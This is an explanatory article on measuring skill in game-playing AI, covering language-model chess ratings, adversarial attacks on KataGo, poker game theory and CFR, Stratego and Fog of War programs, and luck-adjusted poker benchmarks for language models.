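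Newer models are generally stronger, but age cannot explain every gap in their ratings. On ChessBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 are almost level, at 1149 and 1119. On chessbenchllm, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is rated above 2000 at both effort levels tested, while GPT-5.5 is rated no higher than 523 at any level. If the tests differed only in scale, both ratings would shift but the gap would stay the same, so the tests must be measuring partly different things.

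Chessbenchllm gives the best picture of the models of autumn 2026, but its numbers are still rough. It uses fixed ratings for several programs: versions of Maia, a stronger engine called Eubos, and a program that moves at random. Gemini 4 Carbon has played only 13 games at its best setting, and the 95% range for its rating is 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra has played 61, and its range is 1895 to 2096. The site converts Gemini's rating to about 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. That is the level of a strong club player and well below the 2500 needed for a grandmaster title. Even so, 20 language-model entries, some of them the same model at different effort levels, now rank above Maia-1100, which beat every model in Liu and colleagues' test.

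Puzzles avoid some of the problems with ratings. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions that each have one best move according to Stockfish. The model gets each position as a line of text and earns a point only for finding the best move. No model had reached 40% when Epoch AI published the test in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Five human players, most of them rated between 1700 and 2400, each tried about 20 of the puzzles, and the best two scored 75%. Their puzzles were slightly harder than average, so the human scores aren't directly comparable with the models'.

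Epoch AI released a second version of the test in October 2026 and re-ran every model it could. Scores were broadly similar. The new version prompts models to continue if they stop before answering. Some Claude models had often run out of their word budget without giving a move, so their earlier scores partly measured how the test handled long answers.

A high rating can also come from a chess engine inside the model. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model rated 2697. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) reports that Queen contains a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, which is rated 2987 on its own. Without that network, Queen was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

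### Reasoning or memory?

Language models are trained on many chess games, so they might play well by repeating moves from those games. The Spectator noted that almost all the games in the 2025 exhibition began with the Sicilian Defence, a very popular opening.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested for memorisation by starting games from 20 different openings, after each side had made one move. The models' ranking hardly changed. This is fairly weak evidence against memorisation, because opening books cover popular openings for many more moves. A stronger finding is that the models played about equally well in the opening but differed more in the middle of the game, where there is much less to remember.

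Epoch AI's chess puzzles are better protected against memorisation. Each game begins with six random moves by each side, and a weakened Stockfish plays on from there. The resulting positions do not appear in any other source, so a model can't have memorised the answers, although it may still recognise familiar patterns.

Pattern recognition alone can produce quite good chess. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is the strongest model on chessbenchllm that does not write out its reasoning. Its rating of 1643, based on 118 games, is higher than o3's. But most other models without reasoning play badly. In Kolasani and colleagues' games against a random player, models trained to reason won 45.4% on average, while the others won 0.7%. Together with the gains from greater reasoning effort, this suggests that working through a position helps, though a good rating does not prove that a model has done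 so.

*ChessBench* attributes illegal moves to models losing track of the board. Its main evidence is that Claude Opus made a legal move 8% of the time without help and 73% of the time with a list of legal moves. But a player can know where every piece is and still misjudge which moves the rules allow. Game Arena gives models the current position on every turn, so they do not have to remember it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues still found that leaving the king in check was a common error. Most of the weaker models' failed attempts came in the second half of the game, when positions are less familiar. Even with the list, Claude Opus chose an illegal move 27% of the time, and neither losing track of the board nor misunderstanding the rules explains this well.

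The newest models make far fewer of these errors. On chessbenchllm, 99.8% of Gemini 4 Carbon's first attempts are legal at its best setting, compared with 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. If errors were independent, Gemini would get through 40 moves without an illegal attempt 92% of the time and Claude 48% of the time. Under strict forfeit rules, a small difference in accuracy can therefore have a large effect on results.

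### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

A rating measures how well a player does against the opponents it has met. KataGo, a free Go program that learned mainly by self-play, is far stronger than any human in normal games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacking program played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats, and used KataGo's network to predict that copy's replies.

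One early attack caused KataGo to end games too soon, but Go players objected that it worked only because of the scoring rules used for computers. The next attack didn't depend on those rules. The attacking program led KataGo to build a large loop of stones, then surrounded and captured the loop. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the loop. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won most games when KataGo searched millions of positions per move.

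The attacking program beat KataGo but was poor at ordinary Go, and human amateurs could beat it easily. KataGo beats those amateurs, so no set of Elo ratings can describe all three results, because ratings rank players in a single order. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, also learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without help from a computer.

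In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attacking programs against each. KataGo's developers had added positions with loops to its training, but a new attack still won 91% of games. The researchers then trained KataGo against successive attacks for nine rounds, and another new attack won 81%. The third defence was a Go program they built with a different type of neural network, and an attack won 78% of games against it. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the loop.

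Zermelo's theorem guarantees that Go has a strategy no opponent can exploit, provided the rules make every game end. KataGo did not find such a strategy through self-play, because its copies rarely built the loops of stones that attackers exploit. Testers can look for such weaknesses by training an opponent to find them, or by estimating exploitability, which is how much a strategy can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. Chessbenchllm's ratings of language models come almost entirely from games against engines and other models. Its developer expects the models to do worse against humans, who are better at finding a weakness and using it again.

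## Why does hidden information call for different play?

A player who follows the plan for the seven-counter game can announce it in advance and still win, but a poker player can't do this. If a poker player bets only with good cards, opponents will fold to every bet, so the good cards will win very little. The player has to bet with some bad cards too, and opponents must not be able to tell these bets from the others.

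### Kuhn poker

Kuhn's three-card poker is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king, and the king is highest. Ann and Ben each put one chip into the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. Ann acts first and has two choices:

- She can bet one more chip. Ben then either calls by adding a chip of his own, or folds and gives up the pot.
- She can check, which means passing without a bet. Ben can then check too, or he can bet a chip, and Ann must call or fold.

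If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot. The winner gains two chips if one player bet and the other called, and one chip otherwise.

Nobody should fold a king or call with a jack. Betting with a queen gains nothing, because an opponent with a jack will fold and one with a king will call. The hard decisions are whether to bluff with a jack and whether to call a bet with a queen.

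Suppose Ann checks with a queen and Ben bets. If she folds, she loses 1 chip. If she calls, she wins 2 chips if Ben has the jack and loses 2 if he has the king. Let *p* be the probability that Ben is bluffing with a jack. Calling earns Ann an average of 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2. This equals −1, the result of folding, when *p* = 1/4. Ben should therefore make one bluff for every three "value bets", which are bets with a hand that is likely to win. He is equally likely to have the jack or the king, and he bets with every king, so he should bluff with one jack in three.

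At any other ratio, Ann can take advantage of him. If Ben never bluffs, she can fold her queen whenever he bets and win an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If he bluffs with every jack, she can call with every queen and win an average of 1/6. If he bluffs with one jack in three, she loses at least 1/18 on average. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), Gabriele Farina of MIT describes the general problem: "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it".

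Ann has to randomise as well. If she always folded her queen, Ben would bluff with every jack, and if she always called, he would never bluff. Calling one time in three makes bluffing and checking equally good for him. The table shows the results for the six equally likely deals when Ann always checks first and both players use these probabilities.

| Ann's card | Ben's card | What happens after Ann checks | Ann's average result |
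|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Ben checks and wins | −1 |
| Jack | King | Ben bets and Ann folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Ben bluffs 1/3 of the time; Ann calls 1/3 of his bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | Ben bets; Ann calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Ben bluffs 1/3 of the time; Ann calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Ben checks and loses | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, so Ann's average over the six deals is −1/18 of a chip, which is the value of the game to the first player. Ann has other equilibrium strategies in which she sometimes bets first, again betting kings three times as often as jacks, but they all give the same average.

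Ben's choices have to be unpredictable from hand to hand. If he bluffed with every third jack, the ratio would be right, but Ann could learn the pattern.

### Why a position cannot be solved alone

When Ann has a queen and Ben bets, only one decision remains. A chess program could easily solve a position this close to the end by comparing the results of the two moves. Here, Ann's better move depends on how often Ben would have bet with a jack, even if he actually has the king.

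The value of a hand also depends on what its owner would have done with a different hand. If Ben never bluffs, Ann folds her queen and he wins one chip with his king. If he sometimes bluffs with a jack, she has a reason to call, and he can win two chips with his king.

This rules out two simple ways of adapting chess search to poker. One is to have the program treat the jack and king as equally likely whenever Ben bets. Calling with a queen would then break even, while folding would lose a chip, so the program would always call. Ben could respond by betting only with his king, which would raise the program's average loss from 1/18 to 1/6.

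One way for a program to handle hidden cards is to deal them at random many times, solve each deal as if all the cards were face up, and average the results. But no one falls for a bluff when the cards are face up, so the program would never calculate any benefit from bluffing.

Hidden information also makes the worst cases harder. In the hardest perfect-information games, finding out whether a player can force a win takes exponential time, or very roughly 2ⁿ steps for a position of size *n*. In 1984 John Reif proved that the hardest games with private information take doubly exponential time, or roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps. For *n* = 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, while 2 to the power of 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

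Reif's result applies to families of games whose positions can grow without limit, so we can't use it to judge how hard any particular game is. If the whole game tree fits in a computer's memory, hidden information adds much less work. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that the time needed to solve a two-player zero-sum game grows only polynomially with the size of its tree, as long as the players never forget what they have seen. Most games that people play have trees far too large for this method.

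### Learning from regret

Most strong poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007. CFR builds on regret matching, a simpler rule that the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000.

The regret for a move is how much more the player would have earned by choosing it. Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors chooses rock and loses 1 point to paper. Choosing paper would have earned 0, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have earned 1, so its regret is 2. Regret matching adds up the regrets from all earlier rounds and chooses each move with probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. After this one round, the player would choose paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

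If both players use this rule in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies over all rounds approach a Nash equilibrium, even though their latest strategies may keep changing.

CFR applies regret matching separately at every information set. It has to allow for the fact that a player reaches some information sets more often than others. For an information set *I* and a move *a*, it calculates

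v(*I*, *a*) = Σ P(*h*) · u(*h*, *a*),

where the sum covers every position *h* in *I*. P(*h*) is the probability that chance and the opponent's choices lead to *h*, and u(*h*, *a*) is the player's average payoff after choosing *a* there. P(*h*) leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach *I*, which is why the method is called counterfactual.

The procedure is as follows:

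1. Start with a strategy that gives every move an equal chance.
2. Calculate v(*I*, *a*) for every move at every information set.
3. Subtract the average value of the current strategy at *I* from each v(*I*, *a*) to get the regrets, and add them to the running totals.
4. Set new probabilities by regret matching.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then use the average strategy.

In the first round of Kuhn poker, suppose Ann has checked with a queen and Ben has bet. He holds either the jack or the king. Each deal has a probability of 1/6, and Ben bets half the time with either card, so P(*h*) is 1/12 for each. Calling is worth 2/12 − 2/12 = 0, and folding is worth −2/12. Ann's current strategy chooses each half the time, so it is worth −1/12. Calling therefore has a regret of +1/12 and folding −1/12, so Ann will always call here in the next round. As she calls more often, Ben gains less from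 bluffing and does it less, which reduces what she gains from calling. Over many rounds, the players' average strategies settle close to the ratios derived above.

CFR needs no built-in rules for bluffing. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at Alberta used a faster version to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. No-limit hold'em allows many more bet sizes, so its game tree is too large to solve this way.

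### Searching over beliefs

To play no-limit hold'em well, programs needed a way to search during the game. The solution was to search from a set of beliefs instead of a single position. The program keeps a probability for every hand each player might hold, based on the betting so far and the strategies it has calculated. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium above, for example, when Ben bets, he has a jack with probability 1/4 and a king with probability 3/4.

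DeepStack, from Alberta and two universities in Prague, introduced a version of this in 2016. At each decision, it used CFR to solve the next few moves for all possible hands at once, and a neural network estimated what each hand would be worth beyond that point. To keep each new calculation from introducing a weakness, DeepStack tracked how much each opposing hand could expect to win under DeepStack's earlier plan and looked for a new plan that gave none of them more. It played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players. Eleven completed the 3,000 hands requested, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

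Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading poker professionals in a 20-day, 120,000-hand match in January 2017. Before the match, it had calculated a complete strategy for a simplified version of the game that grouped similar hands and bet sizes together. It then solved the later betting rounds in more detail as it played. Overnight, it calculated responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used and its original strategy did not cover.

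In 2020 Brown and colleagues at Facebook introduced ReBeL, which trains a neural network by self-play much as AlphaZero does, except that the network evaluates a set of beliefs instead of a board position. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the professionals who had lost to Libratus, over 7,500 hands. *Student of Games* (2021) describes a single algorithm in this tradition that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard.

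These systems work well in poker because there are few enough possible hands to list, the betting is public, and a player's cards do not change which bets are legal. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, so a belief about the opponent's arrangement would have to cover about 10³³ possibilities.

### DeepNash learns without search

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, avoided the problem by not searching. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained a neural network to choose a move directly from the last 40 moves and what a player can see (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

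Ordinary self-play can go round in circles when information is hidden. In the coin game with the tin cup, Ben learns to guess heads if Ann usually chooses heads. Ann then switches to tails, Ben follows her, and neither settles on choosing at random. DeepNash used a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics to prevent this. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference strategy for each player, and change the rewards so that moving away from it is costly. A player who chooses move *a* with probability π(*a*), when the reference probability is π_ref(*a*), loses η log(π(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)). The opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. The number η sets the size of the penalty.
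2. Train both players on the changed game until their strategies stop moving.
3. Make the resulting strategies the new references.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, which is the same as the coin game. They set η to 0.2 and start with a reference strategy of 99.9% heads for both players. After one round, the player trying to match chooses heads 89.6% of the time, and the other player chooses heads 26.3%. Further rounds bring both closer to the equilibrium of 50% heads.

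DeepNash learned to bluff and to give up pieces for information. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which DeepNash chased a strong enemy piece with a scout, one of the weakest pieces. Its human opponent mistook the scout for the most powerful piece on the board and lost a spy trying to ambush it. In another game, DeepNash gave up two strong pieces to find out where the opponent's best pieces were. It was behind on material but estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won.

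In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest website for Stratego players, and reached third place in the rankings. Two human players still had higher ratings, and the 50 games were not a match against a world champion, so DeepMind's announcement that Stratego had been "mastered" was too strong.

### Recent systems

Three newer systems have beaten the best human players available in games with much more hidden information than poker. Only two of them search during play.

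#### Obscuro

Fog of War chess follows most of the rules of chess, but players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player wins by capturing the king, and nobody announces a check. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program built to play the game.

Earlier search methods started from everything the players know in common. Ann has to consider what Ben might think, what Ben thinks she might think, and so on. In Fog of War chess, this reasoning can connect positions that look unrelated. Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which nine levels of it connect two positions.

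Obscuro follows the chain of what each player knows about the other's knowledge for only a few steps. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred. It builds a small game tree from these positions and its calculations on the previous move. If Obscuro knows that its opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled out a position, it drops that position from the tree. It then uses a version of CFR to find an approximate equilibrium while adding promising moves to the tree. The chess engine Stockfish scores the new positions as if both players could see the whole board. Dropping positions is not always safe in theory, because some of them could affect the best strategy.

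Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program. It also won 97 of 100 completed games against humans of varying ratings. In August 2024 it played 20 games over two days against the top-ranked player on Chess.com's Fog of War list and won 16 of them. Both players had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. Serious players of this variant rarely play slower games, and the match did not test how the human would have done with more time.

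Obscuro randomises less than the strategy it calculates. It mixes among at most three moves, and only when it rates mixing as safe. This version scored 70.2% against one that mixed more freely. DeepNash also filters out moves that its network gives a low probability. Good play may have to be random in theory, but an approximate strategy often gives small probabilities to moves that are mistakes.

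#### Ataraxos

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that combines learning with search to play Stratego. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica, it made large changes to its strategy early in training and small ones later to avoid cycling through the same strategies.

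Ataraxos has a second neural network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. The program samples some plausible arrangements instead of having to list every possible one, plays out each candidate move in them, and favours the moves that turn out best. According to chrisg777 (2025), in notes on a lecture by Sokota that share the paper's title, these trial games stop after a set number of moves, when the program estimates who is winning. A separate network chooses the starting arrangement, one square at a time.

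Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, according to its online game archive. Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy would not change during the series, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. This makes the result stronger evidence than a single game would be, although 20 games still give one person few chances to find a flaw. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against players who challenged it at the 2025 world championship, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026).

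Sokota and colleagues estimate that training cost a few thousand dollars. They trained the main program on 16 graphics processors for a week, and the network that guesses hidden pieces on another four processors for four days. They estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Slashdot attributes much of the saving to a fast simulator and a learning method that needed about 34 times fewer games.

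#### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's base, called a general. Players see only the squares they own and the squares next to them, though a public scoreboard shows how much land and how many soldiers each player has. Moves are also simultaneous, since both players choose one every half second without seeing the other's choice.

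Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for the two-player game in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent does not search, and it learned only by playing against the current version of itself. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. At first, two players moving at random would almost never find each other's general, so they started training with the generals only 2 to 6 squares apart and gradually increased the distance to between 17 and 28.

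The agent was first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder, where it won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. Its speed may account for part of this lead, since a program can make a considered move every half second for a whole game and a human may not keep up.

Although the agent has no separate system for tracking beliefs, its network appears to contain something similar. Straka and colleagues examined a part of the network that gives some areas of the map more weight than others. After the players had met but before the agent had seen the enemy general, the area with the most weight contained the general 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This does not prove that the agent uses the information to choose its moves.

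Straka and colleagues trained the agent with a policy gradient method, a general type of reinforcement learning that makes moves more likely if they lead to better results than expected. Max Rudolph and colleagues found that carefully tuned general methods could match or beat methods based on game theory on standard test games. Researchers had long assumed that the game-theory methods would do clearly better when information is hidden, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. Hidden information changes what counts as good play, but a program may not need a specialised training method to learn to play well.

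### How much is hidden?

Imperfect-information games differ greatly in how much information they hide. We can compare them by counting the positions in an information set, or by counting all the positions that are possible given only the players' common knowledge. The older search methods have to deal with the second, larger set.

| Game | Positions one player cannot tell apart | Positions possible given common knowledge |
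|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, after the deal | 2 | 6 |
| Two-player hold'em, after the deal | 1,225 | 1.6 million |
| Fog of War chess, during play | Often 10⁶, sometimes 10⁹ | Can reach 10¹⁸ |
| Stratego, after both players set up | 1.4 × 10³³ | 2 × 10⁶⁶ |

The hold'em figures come from counting the two-card hands each player could have, and the Stratego figures come from counting the ways to arrange each player's 40 pieces. Perolat and colleagues give 10⁶⁶ possible set-ups for each player, but that is the number for both players together.

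The table conflicts with a claim about Obscuro. Zhang and Sandholm call Fog of War chess the largest turn-based zero-sum game, measured by imperfect information, in which a program has reached superhuman level, and the largest zero-sum game in which search with imperfect information has succeeded. Stratego is also turn-based and zero-sum, and it hides far more by either count. When Zhang and Sandholm first published the claim in June 2025, DeepNash had reached only third place in Stratego and did not search. Ataraxos made both parts of the claim outdated five months later. Zhang and Sandholm still kept the claim in their March 2026 text, which does not cite Ataraxos, and repeated it in their ICLR abstract (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026).

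A game with more possible hidden arrangements is not always harder, because the hidden information may behave differently. In Stratego, the number of possible arrangements shrinks as pieces move and fight, and a revealed piece usually stays identified. In Fog of War chess, the number of possible positions can rise from hundreds to millions and fall back to hundreds within a few moves. Obscuro can keep a full list of these positions in memory, which would be impossible at the start of a Stratego game.

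## How is skill measured when the cards are hidden?

Counting wins can mislead about who plays better in poker, though it gives a fair idea in chess. Luck in the cards can keep a weak player ahead for thousands of hands, and an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy does not exploit a player's predictability.

### How much luck is in a poker score?

Poker researchers usually report results in big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A strong professional wins about 5 bb/100, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

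Results of single poker hands vary so much that measuring a player's skill takes many hands. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports on a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em between computer programs, in which the result of one hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. The standard error of a player's win rate after *n* hands is therefore about 1300/√*n* big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), or 18 bb/100 after 5,000 hands. A tester would need about 260,000 hands to distinguish a professional's win rate of 5 bb/100 from zero with 95% confidence.

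Matches against humans rarely last that long. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

### Replaying the same deals

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to play every deal twice, with the players swapping seats and cards. Suppose player A gets the better cards and wins 40 big blinds. In the replay, player B gets those cards and wins 25. A finishes 15 ahead, and most of the luck of the deal has cancelled out.

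Game Arena uses these mirrored deals for its poker matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffled the decks for each 100-hand match in advance, then ran the match again with the same decks and the seats swapped. A human would soon recognise the replayed hands, but a language model that starts a new conversation has no memory of them.

Some luck remains, because players who choose at random may choose differently in the replay. One different bet can also change the rest of the hand.

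### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

Burch and colleagues' AIVAT method estimates how lucky each event in a hand was and subtracts that luck from the result. For example, in the Kuhn poker equilibrium described earlier, Ann always checks first and loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

Suppose Ann gets the king and Ben gets the queen. Both check, and Ann wins 1 chip. This deal is always worth 1 chip to her, while the average deal is worth −1/18, so she gained 19/18 of a chip from the cards. Subtracting that from her winnings leaves −1/18, her true average.

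Suppose Ann gets the queen and Ben gets the king. This deal is worth −4/3 chips to her, 23/18 below average. Ben bets, and she loses 1 chip if she folds or 2 if she calls. Adding back 23/18 gives 5/18 for folding and −13/18 for calling. The results still differ because Ann chose at random. Folding loses 1/3 of a chip less than her strategy loses on average at this point, and calling loses 2/3 more. Correcting for this makes both results −1/18.

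In general, for each event with outcome *o*, AIVAT adds the correction

E[u(*a*)] − u(*o*),

where u(*a*) estimates what the hand is worth after outcome *a*, and E is the average over every outcome that could have occurred. AIVAT applies this to the cards and to the choices of any player whose strategy the tester knows. It also replaces that player's actual cards with an average over all the hands they could have held, weighted by how likely they were to bet the same way with each. The opponent cannot see those cards, so would have acted identically.

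Burch and colleagues proved that the corrections average zero whatever estimates the tester uses. Poor estimates remove less luck, but they do not favour either player. In hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a tester needs about a tenth as many.

The proof assumes that the tester fixes the estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately broke this rule using 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals. They tuned the estimates afterwards so that all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Used properly, AIVAT can correct a misleading result. Pluribus lost chips overall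 over those hands, but the adjusted scores showed that it was superhuman.

### Exploitability

Removing luck gives a more accurate score against one opponent, but the score does not show how the player would do against someone who had studied their habits.

Suppose a rock, paper, scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The player breaks even against an opponent who chooses all three equally often. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so the player loses an average of 0.25 points per game. No opponent can do better, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

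For a strategy *s* in a two-player zero-sum game, the formula is

exploitability(*s*) = *v* − min u(*s*, *t*),

where *v* is the value of the game, u(*s*, *t*) is the average payoff of *s* against an opposing strategy *t*, and the minimum is over all possible *t*. In rock, paper, scissors, *v* is 0. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0 in any such game.

In Kuhn poker, if Ben never bluffs and Ann adapts, his average gain of 1/18 of a chip becomes a loss of 1/18, so his exploitability is 1/9. But if Ann keeps to her equilibrium strategy, he still wins 1/18 on average, so a test against equilibrium play would give him a perfect score.

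In a small game, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly by finding the best reply at every information set. *Teaching AI Agent to Play Poker Strategically Through Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an exploitability of 0.0015 for a Kuhn poker strategy after 10,000 rounds of CFR, and 0.011 for a Leduc poker strategy after 2,000. No-limit hold'em is too large for this calculation. A tester can instead train a program to attack the strategy, as researchers did against KataGo, but the attacker's winnings give only a minimum for exploitability, because a better attacker might win more.

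### Circular results

Suppose A always plays rock, B always plays scissors and C always plays paper. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If each pair plays the same number of games, all three get the same Elo rating. Equal ratings imply even matches, but in each pairing the same player wins every game.

Ratings also depend on who else is playing. Adding a second player who always chose scissors would move A to the top of the ratings, even though A's play had not changed. A player who chose all three moves equally often would break even against everyone and get an average rating, despite being the only player nobody could exploit.

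Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in Game Arena's combined ratings, which assume that one number can describe a model's strength.

### The GTO Wizard benchmark

"GTO" stands for "game theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play. The company GTO Wizard makes poker training software, and its program, GTO Wizard AI, approximates an equilibrium strategy in real time. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by an average of 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

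In March 2026 Provost and colleagues published results for language models that each played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against this program. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The models received the cards, the betting history and the legal actions as text, and had no calculators or other tools. Four simple programs also played, for comparison. All figures in the table are in bb/100.

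| Player | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error | Raw result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | −44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
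| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | −24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | −58.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 | −159.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | −190.2 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269.3 |
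| Random | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |
| Always all-in | −380.6 | 2.2 | −332.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both won chips against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program, but AIVAT, a method that corrects for luck, shows that they were lucky. GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held lowers this to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for choices by the program that happened to favor GPT-5.4 leaves −17.8 after rounding.

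The top five results are too close to rank with confidence, but the larger gaps are clear, including the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 in less than three years. GPT-5.4 lost more than three times as much without reasoning as with it. GPT-4 and the two smallest GPT-5.4 models lost more than a player who folds whenever possible would have.

Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. GPT-4 once wrote that the shared cards on the table included five fives.

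### Value mistakes and frequency mistakes

Provost and colleagues divide errors into two types. A value mistake, such as folding a king in Kuhn poker, is a move that equilibrium play never includes and that loses money even against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is playing an equilibrium move too often or too rarely, such as never bluffing with a jack. Nobody can make a value mistake in rock, paper, scissors, because every move breaks even against an equilibrium player.

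Provost and colleagues state that their benchmark tests only for value mistakes, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 big blinds per 100 hands is therefore a minimum estimate of its exploitability, and an opponent who studied the model might win much more.

There are signs that an adaptive opponent could exploit the models. When the opponent opened with a bet, GPT-5.3 raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could fold to its raises. Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are "likely highly exploitable", but they did not test this with an adaptive opponent.

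The prompt may also have encouraged predictable play. Its stated goal was to maximise winnings against a program that approximates equilibrium, and mixing moves brings no benefit against such an opponent. The models might vary their play more if the prompt described an opponent that adapts.

### Newer models and expert rules

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026, also using AIVAT. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 (standard error 2.5) and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 (standard error 2.8). Given these errors, neither result is clearly better than GPT-5.3's.

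They then gave the models a harness called PokerSkill, which contains rules written by experienced poker players. At each decision, it takes these steps:

1. Ordinary code classifies the hand, the shared cards and the betting so far.
2. The code selects the advice that applies to that situation.
3. It works out how much more betting the hand can justify and removes unsuitable moves.
4. The language model chooses from the moves that remain.

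| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
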